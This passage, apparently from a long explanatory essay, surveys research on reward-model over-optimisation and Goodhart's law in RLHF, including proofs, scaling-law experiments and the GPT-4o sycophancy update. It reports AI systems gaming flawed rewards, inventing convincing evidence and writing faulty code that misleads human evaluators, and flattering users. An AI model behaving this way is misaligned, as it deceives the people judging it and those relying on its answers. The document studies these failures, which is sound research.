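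The result is different if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Two people with a combined height of four metres are probably both very tall, but if two people have a combined wealth of a billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it, because wealth has a heavy tail and height does not. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal does not, an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error and an ordinary value of the goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of the goal falls back to the average for unselected options as the required score rises.

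For example, suppose the visits model scores 999 plans in 1,000 perfectly, but overrates the remaining one by somewhere between 100 and 1,000 points. (This error has an upper limit, so its tail is not strictly heavy, but the effect is similar.) The true values again have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The developer would probably miss the fault in testing, because 30 held-out choices involve only 60 plans and there is a 94% chance that none of them is affected. But the assistant searches far more plans than that:

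| Plans searched | Chance of including an overrated plan | Average value of the booked plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 300 | 26% | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.0 |

Searching more plans helps at first. Beyond about 150, the growing risk of choosing an overrated plan outweighs the benefit, and by 5,000 the assistant does no better than if it chose at random.

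El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar rise and fall when the goal has a maximum and the errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. Past a certain point, the correlation between score and value even becomes negative among the top-scoring options. A worse option needs a larger error to reach a given score, and power-law errors that exceed a threshold tend to do so in proportion to that threshold. Among the options that reach the score, the worst therefore tend to score highest.

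They estimate that selection can become counterproductive once it keeps a smaller fraction of the options than

√(1/ρ² - 1)

where ρ is the correlation between score and value across all options. If ρ is 0.9, this is about half of the options. If ρ is 0.99, it is the top 14%. The visits assistant keeps one plan in 300, which would require a correlation of about 0.999994.

These figures are not a general rule. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the score becomes an excellent guide to the goal at the top of the range. Even when the error has the heavier tail, the harm can begin only under very strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, it began only when the system was selecting about one option in four million.

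### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers often rely on a KL penalty to stop a policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail completely if the scores have a heavy tail. A policy can then raise its average score by making a few outputs with enormous scores slightly more likely, while leaving almost all of its outputs unchanged.

Suppose scores under the original policy have a heavy tail, with a probability of 1/x³ that a score exceeds x. Scores above a million then occur once in 10¹⁸ outputs. A new policy could produce them once in 100,000 outputs and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the original policy would be only about 0.0003 nats. If the tail were not heavy, and the probability of a score above x were exp(-x), the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10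 nats.

The new policy is no better for people, because 99,999 in 100,000 outputs are unchanged. Increasing the weight of the penalty does not solve the problem. Under any fixed weight, the policy can reach ever larger scores with an ever smaller penalty, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing. Developers could prevent the problem by capping the scores, but a cap can introduce other errors. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

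Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and with the larger one they also scored 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, although the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then used an algorithm to search for sequences with extremely high scores. Putting the best one it found into 1% of a policy's outputs would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This suggests that the errors have light tails too, but there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, too many to search fully, and both models are small by current standards.

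Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise the goal's expected value without limit. Yet in experiments with reward models, optimisation has eventually made the outputs worse. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the errors are not independent of the goal.

### Errors that depend on the goal

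Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. When the goal and the error are both normal, they find that the expected goal among options scoring above a high threshold m is about

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m

Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is negative if the error tends to be larger for worse options. With a = b and c = 0, the fraction is one half, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that, in this case, selection still helps even when the goal and the error are dependent.

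But they assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that the fraction is positive. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = -1.5, the fraction is minus one quarter, so the person loses a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. A developer would probably notice such a bad model, though, because its scores would be negatively correlated with the goal even before optimisation.

Dependence between error and true value is more dangerous when ordinary tests do not reveal it. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model scores exceptional options perfectly, but its scores for ordinary ones, worth between -1 and 1, contain normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of value, and their tails are light. But an option that scores 10 is almost certainly an ordinary one with a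 large error. As the system raises its threshold, the expected value of what it selects approaches 1 but never exceeds it. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because ordinary options worth nearly 1 need the smallest errors to pass.) This is the harmful version of the optimiser's curse, in which the noise varies between options.

Much worse cases are possible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct one in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of value, but have the heaviest tails for the worst options. As the score required for selection rises, the expected value of the selected option falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors tend to accompany low values, and selection drives the goal towards its minimum. There, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail alone does not show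 how dangerous an error is.

These cases are constructions, and the proofs do not show how common similar cases are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between a system and its users makes them more likely. They simulated a service that recommends items to a user who gradually comes to want more of whatever they have already seen. They drew 100,000 versions of the service, which differed in how strongly they reacted to the user's answers, and scored each one with a model that underestimated this habit-forming effect. Across all versions, the scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. The version with the highest score had a predicted satisfaction of 61,099 but an actual satisfaction of only 986, while the best version achieved 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real services.

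### What the model leaves out

One common source of dependent errors is a feature missing from the value model. If the visits model counts only company, it ignores the value of everything else in the woman's day. When more company leaves less time for the rest, the model's error grows as her day gets worse.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study omissions of this kind. They describe the world as a list of attributes, and people would like more of each. Resources are scarce, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes.

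Under these assumptions, a system that fully optimises the proxy pushes every omitted attribute to its lowest level. If one were still above that level, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention, the example caps the sum of the four numbers' squares at 100. No number can fall below zero. The best arrangement is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the service starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18. If it optimises only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure, the total may rise at first, possibly to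 20. But the service will continue until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are zero, for a total of about 14.1.

This argument depends on scarcity. An omitted attribute that did not compete with the others would be safe, because the system would gain nothing by reducing it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the damage can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, any big enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. With some further assumptions, the first condition holds if, for example, people value each additional gain in an attribute less as they get more of it.

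The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that this does not properly explain when optimising a proxy does harm. In one of Neth's examples, people value happiness x and beauty y equally, and scarce resources require that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

A system that maximises happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If it started with 3 units of each, the total value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so people are slightly better off despite losing all the beauty. The first part of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition holds in both cases. It fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, although optimising a proxy can still do harm there.

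Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its lowest level, and any possible world with that attribute at its lowest level would be worse than the present one. Under this condition, fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than at the start. The condition seems likely to hold for many omissions. If the visits model omitted sleep, for example, no amount of company could make up for losing all sleep. Neth acknowledges that the result applies only in the long run. It does not show how soon the harm begins, and a system that stopped early might do only good.

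Designers cannot avoid the problem just by being more careful. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI objectives to contracts between people, which also leave things out. Human workers fill many of the gaps by considering what their community would think is wrong, and the paper argues that AI systems will have to do the same.

Features that people cannot report are especially likely to be missing. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2019) notes that people may not know the full extent of their own values. Suppose the woman enjoys visits partly because she makes the tea and feels useful, but she thinks she enjoys only the conversation. The plans do not mention tea, so the model has no feature for it. The assistant might then send a carer who makes the tea for her, which leaves more time for company. If she had known that she enjoyed making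 the tea, she could have told the developer to include it.

Learning from choices can repair such an omission only if the feature, or something closely related to it, is in the data and varies between the options. The woman's health in the spring met neither condition, so the model could not have learned that it mattered, however many choices from those months it was trained on.

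## What experiments show about over-optimised value models

The mathematics shows that optimising a flawed value model can do harm, but not how common the harm is or how soon it begins. To measure this, researchers need both the value model's score, which rises as optimisation pressure increases, and a second score that measures what people actually want. Over-optimisation begins when the second score stops improving while the first is still rising.

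Getting the second score from people is expensive because tracing a curve takes many judgements at each level of optimisation. Most researchers therefore use a gold evaluator instead, as Wu did when testing reversed labels.

### A model in place of the human judge

The method goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", scores and used them to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. When they optimised language models against each proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

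Two formulas fit the curves well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and set the original policy's score to zero. The gold score is then

best-of-n: d × (α - β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α - β × log(d))

Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score climbs and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back. Their values depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. They chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it also fitted a later experiment that went up to n = 60,000.

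Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

In this example, going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 loses only a little of the gain, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion. Best-of-n over-optimises slowly because its divergence is close to log(n) - 1 when n is large. Reaching 10 nats therefore takes about 60,000 samples, and each further nat multiplies that number by about 2.7, so 15 nats would take about nine million. OpenAI concludes that best-of-n is suitable only for small amounts of optimisation.

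Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the policy's KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same change in the gold score, both as that score rose and as it fell. A policy can change in ways that affect neither score, and those changes still count towards the divergence. So 10 nats of reinforcement learning and 10 nats of best-of-n are not equal amounts of optimisation. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods by proxy score instead, the results were much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

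### Which errors the curves reveal

Independent, normally distributed noise would only have slowed the rise in the gold score, so the fall must have come from another kind of noise or from something else. Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart is mainly responsible, and they give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

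On this reading, β measures how badly a reward model performs under distribution shift. β decreased smoothly as reward models grew larger, while for reinforcement learning α barely depended on their size. A larger reward model therefore raised the peak and delayed the fall, but did not prevent it.

More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

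Gao and colleagues found that policy size had little effect on over-optimisation when they compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is evidence against the idea that a more capable policy automatically finds more of a reward model's errors. However, they compared only two sizes, and they warn that their curves may not hold once systems are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

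Gao and colleagues also worked out what their formula implies when developers repeatedly collect fresh comparisons and fit new reward models during training. If α and β stay the same each time, and the distances d add up, then splitting the training into k rounds adds β × d × log(k) to the final gold score. This offsets the part of the β term that they attribute to distribution shift, but it doesn't reduce the loss from noise in each reward model.

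### Four years later, with larger models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer models and asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their gold evaluator was a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Meta's Llama 3.3, and their proxies had between 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and looked for the n at which best-of-n selection gave the highest gold score.

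They derived a ceiling on the gain. Suppose the true values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, so the policy knows something about 2pM relevant ones on average, and the best of that many normal draws lies about √(2 × log(2pM)) standard deviations above the mean. A policy that moves further than log(pM) nats from its starting point is spending divergence that the data cannot support.

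Because logarithms grow slowly, adding data raises the ceiling only slightly. With p set to 1 for simplicity, the ceiling is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%.

In the experiments, the best achievable gold score did grow roughly with √log(M). That formula explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy when the labels had no noise, and about 95% when a third of the labels disagreed with the gold evaluator. A curve in plain log(M) fitted the smallest proxy about as well, so the evidence for diminishing returns is much stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. The theory is also an odd match for the experiment, because it assumes that comparisons give no information about answers outside them, whereas the reward model had seen none of the test answers and could score them only by generalising.

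A developer could not reproduce the best scores in practice, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to choose the best n for each proxy, and a developer with a gold evaluator would not need the proxy. They tested selection and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, and left actual training and human judges to future work.

### When the reward is a formula

The same rise and fall can occur without any learned model. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, set up many small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They drew a true reward function at random in each one, mixed it in varying proportions with a second random one, and used the mixtures as proxies. Because the environments were small, they could compute exactly how the true reward changed as they optimised each proxy harder. The true reward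 rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

That figure shows that over-optimisation is neither a fluke nor inevitable, but it does not estimate how often a reward model trained on human comparisons will fail. It counts any fall, however slight, and depends on how different the proxies were and which environments the researchers chose.

Their explanation is geometric. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to the direction in which that reward rises fastest. Training on a proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face. After that, the policy can only move along the face, which may reduce the true reward.

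As a two-dimensional example, suppose the visits assistant divides up to four free hours between company and time alone in the garden. An hour of company is worth 1 point to the woman and an hour in the garden 2, but the proxy reverses these values. Starting from an empty afternoon, the assistant adds two hours of company for every hour in the garden, because this raises the proxy fastest. It fills the four hours with 2 hours 40 minutes of company and 1 hour 20 minutes in the garden, which is worth about 5.3 points to her. It can still raise the proxy by replacing garden time with company, so it ends with four hours of company, worth 4 points to her.

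Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to derive an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the fall. Optimisation stops as soon as the next step could reduce the true reward, which depends on how large the angle between the proxy and the true reward might be. In the example the angle is 37 degrees. If that is all the developer knows, only steps within 53 degrees of the proxy's direction are certain to help, because the two angles must total less than 90. Swapping garden for company is a step at 72 degrees, so the assistant should stop when the hours run out.

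An assistant that stops early gives up some improvement when the proxy was better than feared. If an hour in the garden were really worth 1.5 points and an hour of company 2, the full four hours of company would have been worth 8 points, and stopping early would have left her with 7.3. More than four in five of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues showed no fall in true reward, so a cautious rule will often stop training that was still helping. The developer also has to know how wrong the proxy might be, which is difficult when nobody can write down the true reward.

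Optimising a crude formula can also severely degrade a current language model. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length. Its accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50% to 7%. Nearly all of the drop occurred because the model mostly stopped answering in the required form, which it had used 90% of the time before training and used only 11% of the time afterwards. The reward kept increasing with length beyond the limit on how much the model could write, so its responses filled the available space and the answer at the end was probably cut off. This is a clear Goodhart effect, but it isn't evidence about values learned from people, because the researchers wrote the proxy by hand and did not include correctness in it.

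### When people are the standard

Gold evaluators such as Wu's are themselves reward models and make errors. The one used in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) was 75.2% accurate on validation data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) justifies using a 7-billion-parameter gold evaluator in place of human labellers on the grounds that it is much larger than the proxies. A larger evaluator is harder for a proxy to copy, but its size does not bring its judgements closer to a person's.

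Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments capture only the mismatch between a reward model and its labels. Over-optimisation can also result from a mismatch between the labels and what people really want, which their design cannot detect. One of their examples is evaluators approving of a robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. Gold-evaluator experiments therefore support the premises about distribution shift and optimisation, but provide no evidence for or against the premise about introspection.

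Human ratings do serve as the standard in work by Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They used collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, and asked how much the average human rating would rise if one gave more weight to items with high proxy scores. For gentle optimisation, they prove that the gain is approximately

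A × √KL + B × KL

Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, this has the same form as the best-of-n formula that Gao and colleagues found by trial and error, with A in place of α and B in place of -β. A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. B depends on how good the items with extreme proxy scores are, so two proxies can correlate equally well with human ratings and still have different values of B. With a correlation of 0.5, a standard deviation of 1 and a B of -0.5, the gain at 0.1 nats would be about 0.17 points, compared with 0.22 if B were zero.

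Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. Predictions using both numbers had smaller errors than those using A alone or those based on how consistent the ratings were.

These results cover only the beginning of the curve. Choi and colleagues checked their predictions up to 0.1 nats, and picking the better of two outputs already reaches about 0.19 nats. A negative B means that the gain is slowing, but they don't predict whether it will later reverse. When they trained a language model with direct preference optimization, the gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would have given. A reward model did the scoring in that test. In almost all the others, the proxy was one rater's scores and the standard was the average of the remaining raters' scores. Such a test can reveal one rater's quirks but not a bias that all the raters share,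 because the standard would contain it too.

### Approval without correctness

To detect errors of judgement that raters share, researchers need tasks whose right answers are known independently of the raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

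For the passages, Wen and colleagues used either a reward model trained on human evaluations of such arguments or a general one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests, similar to how their evaluators checked programs by hand.

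| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval went up in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. In the first case, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. They had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. When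 Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the outputs misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

The passages ran to about 5,000 tokens, which few people could read in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's own argument. They were also judging facts, and an evaluator who wrongly believes that a program works may still know perfectly well what she wants from it. The experiment is therefore about people with too little information, like the daughter who rates afternoons from short messages, and does not test introspection.

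In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more basic doubt in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reporting major bugs in the original study's code. They think these bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit, and may explain a large part of the results. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They have not redone the other experiments, and they say their evidence is not comprehensive.

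If they are right, the figures in the table may still describe what happens when a policy learns from a badly broken reward, but they would not show that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. The size of the gap between approval and correctness will remain unknown until somebody repeats the experiments with a sound set-up.

### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues also distinguish between feedback from paid annotators, which standard training uses, and feedback from ordinary users. In April 2025 OpenAI gave user feedback a larger role in training GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

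OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made things worse because it can favour agreeable answers. The model's memory of earlier conversations also added to the problem in some cases.

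OpenAI's tests before release mostly missed the model's sycophancy. The model did well on the company's standard sets of test questions, which were not broad enough to catch it. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI gave their reaction more weight than the doubts of its expert testers. It later said this was "the wrong call".

The user trial was a weak check because OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If users tend to press thumbs-up when a model agrees with them, that tendency raises both the reward in training and the result of the trial. Testing the visits model on more of the woman's choices from the same spring has the same problem.

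Of the evidence so far, this case comes closest to showing flawed human feedback affecting a deployed product, one that OpenAI said 500 million people used each week. The users in the trial were rating answers they had actually received, so the fault was not only that a reward model scored unfamiliar answers inaccurately. But OpenAI changed several things at once, described its diagnosis as an early assessment, and published no curve of quality against optimisation, so the harm may have come from stronger optimisation or simply from a worse mixture of rewards.

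It is also unclear whether the users misjudged what they wanted. Someone who presses thumbs-up for a flattering answer may enjoy it and still wish, a month later, that the model had been honest. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to train a model to several levels of optimisation and ask the same users to rate its answers immediately and again weeks later. OpenAI has said it will give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would at least require collecting the later ratings.

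## Whether a better value model would be enough

Premise 5 is that better modelling cannot remove all the errors that optimisation exploits. Whether this is true depends on what "better" means. A value model could be:

- more accurate on held-out human evidence, such as the 30 choices that the developer of the visits assistant set aside
- more faithful to how people judge, so that it predicts their verdict on any option, however unfamiliar
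- more correct about what people value, whatever they say or choose

Each kind of improvement removes different errors. If "judgement" means the score a person would give an option after seeing it, the model's total error has two parts:

score - value = (score - judgement) + (judgement - value)

The first bracket is the prediction error and the second is the judgement error. A held-out test measures only prediction error, and only for options like those in the evidence. A perfectly faithful model would have no prediction error anywhere but would keep all of the judgement error, and only a correct model would have neither.

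### Small average errors and large regret

Better accuracy in tests is the easiest improvement to achieve, and it guarantees surprisingly little. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much regret a given average error allows. They measure a model's quality by its average squared error over the outputs of the original policy:

ε² = average of (score - true value)²

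Suppose the true values of visit plans run from 0 to 1. One plan in 200 has a flaw that makes it worth 0 to the woman, but the model scores it 1. The model scores all other plans perfectly, and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. Then ε² is 0.005, the typical error is 0.07, and the model ranks about 99% of random pairs correctly. But a set of 300 plans contains at least one flawed plan 78% of the time, and the assistant then books a flawed plan. Its average regret is about 0.7, compared with about 0.45 if it picked plans at random.

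The damage occurs because best-of-n selection can make an output up to n times as likely as before. Here, flawed plans go from 1 in 200 to 78 in 100. Huang and colleagues prove that regret can grow roughly in proportion to

√(n × ε²)

The chance of booking a flawed plan depends only on the product of n and ε², so a wider search can cancel out an improvement in the value model. If the developer made flawed plans ten times rarer but the assistant searched 3,000 plans instead of 300, it would still book a flawed one 78% of the time. Huang and colleagues also saw this effect in experiments. When they used a public reward model for best-of-n selection on school mathematics problems, a language model's accuracy first rose with n and then fell.

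A cleverer way of using the scores can help only up to a point. The limit depends on coverage, or how often the original policy already produces the outputs that a good policy would choose. To measure it, divide each output's probability under the good policy by its probability under the original one, and average the ratios over the good policy's outputs. If the good policy uses only the best 1% of the original outputs, this number, C, is 100. For any selection method, Huang and colleagues can construct a case in which the regret relative to the good policy is at least

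¼ × √(C × ε²)

With C at 100 and ε² at 0.005, this is about 0.18. It is a worst case, and they acknowledge that average squared error may not be the tightest measure of a model's faults.

The guarantee returns if the original policy covers good outputs well and the system does not select much harder than necessary. If no output is more than C times as likely under the good policy as under the original one, best-of-n with n a little larger than C keeps regret to roughly √(C × ε²), ignoring constants and a logarithm. Huang and colleagues also designed a selection method that needs only good average coverage and whose regret stays bounded however large n becomes. Developers need to know the model's error and the policy's coverage to get the best results from either method, but both are usually unknown.

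Poor coverage in the human evidence causes a similar problem. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example in which people compare one pair of actions many times and another pair only once. If the single comparison favors the worse action, the fitted model chooses a bad action, and further comparisons of the first pair do not correct the error.

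### How far a correlation can be trusted

Developers may find it more natural to ask how strongly a value model's scores correlate with the true values. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a proxy hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some ordinary "base" policy, but fully optimising it leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves.

Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. When the cars behave like human drivers, a higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys. When the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the slip roads onto the motorway. Traffic on the motorway moved freely while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely, and total commuting time rose to about 25 times the original. The researchers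 found the same pattern in simulations of a pandemic, insulin treatment and a robot watering tomatoes, and in a language model. In each case, the proxy initially correlated with the true reward, but optimising it without restraint left the true reward below its starting point.

They also prove how much optimisation a correlation can support. If r is the correlation under the base policy, and both gains are in standard deviations, then

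gain in true value ≥ (1/r) × (gain in score - √((1 - r²) × χ²))

Here χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. For a policy that picks at random from the top 10% of outputs, each of those outputs is ten times as likely as before, and χ² is 10 - 1 = 9. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula guarantees these gains:

| Plans the assistant picks from | Guaranteed gain, r = 0.9 | Guaranteed gain, r = 0.99 |
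|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Top 10% | 0.50 | 1.35 |
| Top 1% | none | 1.27 |
| Top 0.1% | none | none |

A better value model extends the range in which optimisation is certain to help, but that range is still limited. Optimisation may keep helping beyond it, but we can't tell from the model's correlation with human values alone whether it will.

### Testing accuracy on the right outputs

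The usual test of a reward model is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, found two problems with relying on this figure.

The pairs used to test a reward model may not resemble what the policy produces. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons, some between answers from a public dataset and some between answers from the policy they planned to train. They treated another reward model's rankings as correct. The model trained only on public answers ranked 76.2% of public pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of the policy's pairs. The model trained only on the policy's answers ranked 63.0% of public pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly. A developer who chose the model with the best public score of the five would have picked the one that was worst at ranking the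 policy's answers. According to Razin and colleagues, reward models that do well on public answers but poorly on the policy's own tend to cause over-optimisation.

The other problem is that accuracy measures only the order of the scores. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers a policy is likely to produce, reinforcement learning improves the policy very slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that training can be arbitrarily slow even with a model that ranks every pair correctly, and that a very inaccurate model can raise the true reward quickly. In their experiments, some imperfect reward models initially improved a language model faster than the gold evaluator did. With longer training, however, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

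Slow training is a nuisance rather than a Goodhart effect. It also doesn't apply to best-of-n selection, for which a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal. So these results show that a developer needs accuracy specifically on the outputs that optimisation will reach, which is much harder to test in advance.

### Whether larger models stay accurate

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models delayed over-optimisation without preventing it. *SoliReward* (2025) reports that when reward models for video generation grew from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, their accuracy rose by up to 5 percentage points on unfamiliar inputs, more than on familiar ones. Going from 8 billion to 14 billion helped much less, possibly because the larger model needed more data or more varied data. Size therefore helps most where value models are weakest, but five points is a modest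 gain, and an unfamiliar test set is much less demanding than optimisation that searches for the model's mistakes.

*RewardDance* (2025) makes the stronger claim that larger reward models resist exploitation better. Its evidence is indirect, since it shows that output scores remained more varied during training with larger reward models, which suggests that the policy had not settled on a single way to exploit them. Varied outputs can still be bad, so the claim needs confirmation from human ratings.

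A reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar inputs depends on how the inputs are unfamiliar, as well as on the model's size. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared ordinary reward models with the implicit ones produced by methods such as direct preference optimization. The implicit models were less accurate when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same, and equally or more accurate when the subject changed, for example from mathematics to code. A single accuracy figure for unfamiliar inputs can therefore hide large differences, and a developer has to guess which kind of change will occur in use.

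### Predicting approval perfectly

If these problems disappeared and a model correctly predicted people's judgement of every possible option, that would be a real improvement. An image optimised to maximise a classifier's confidence that it shows a dog can turn out to be a swirl of eyes and snouts that no person would call a dog. The improved model would never make this mistake, because it would rule out anything people would reject on sight.

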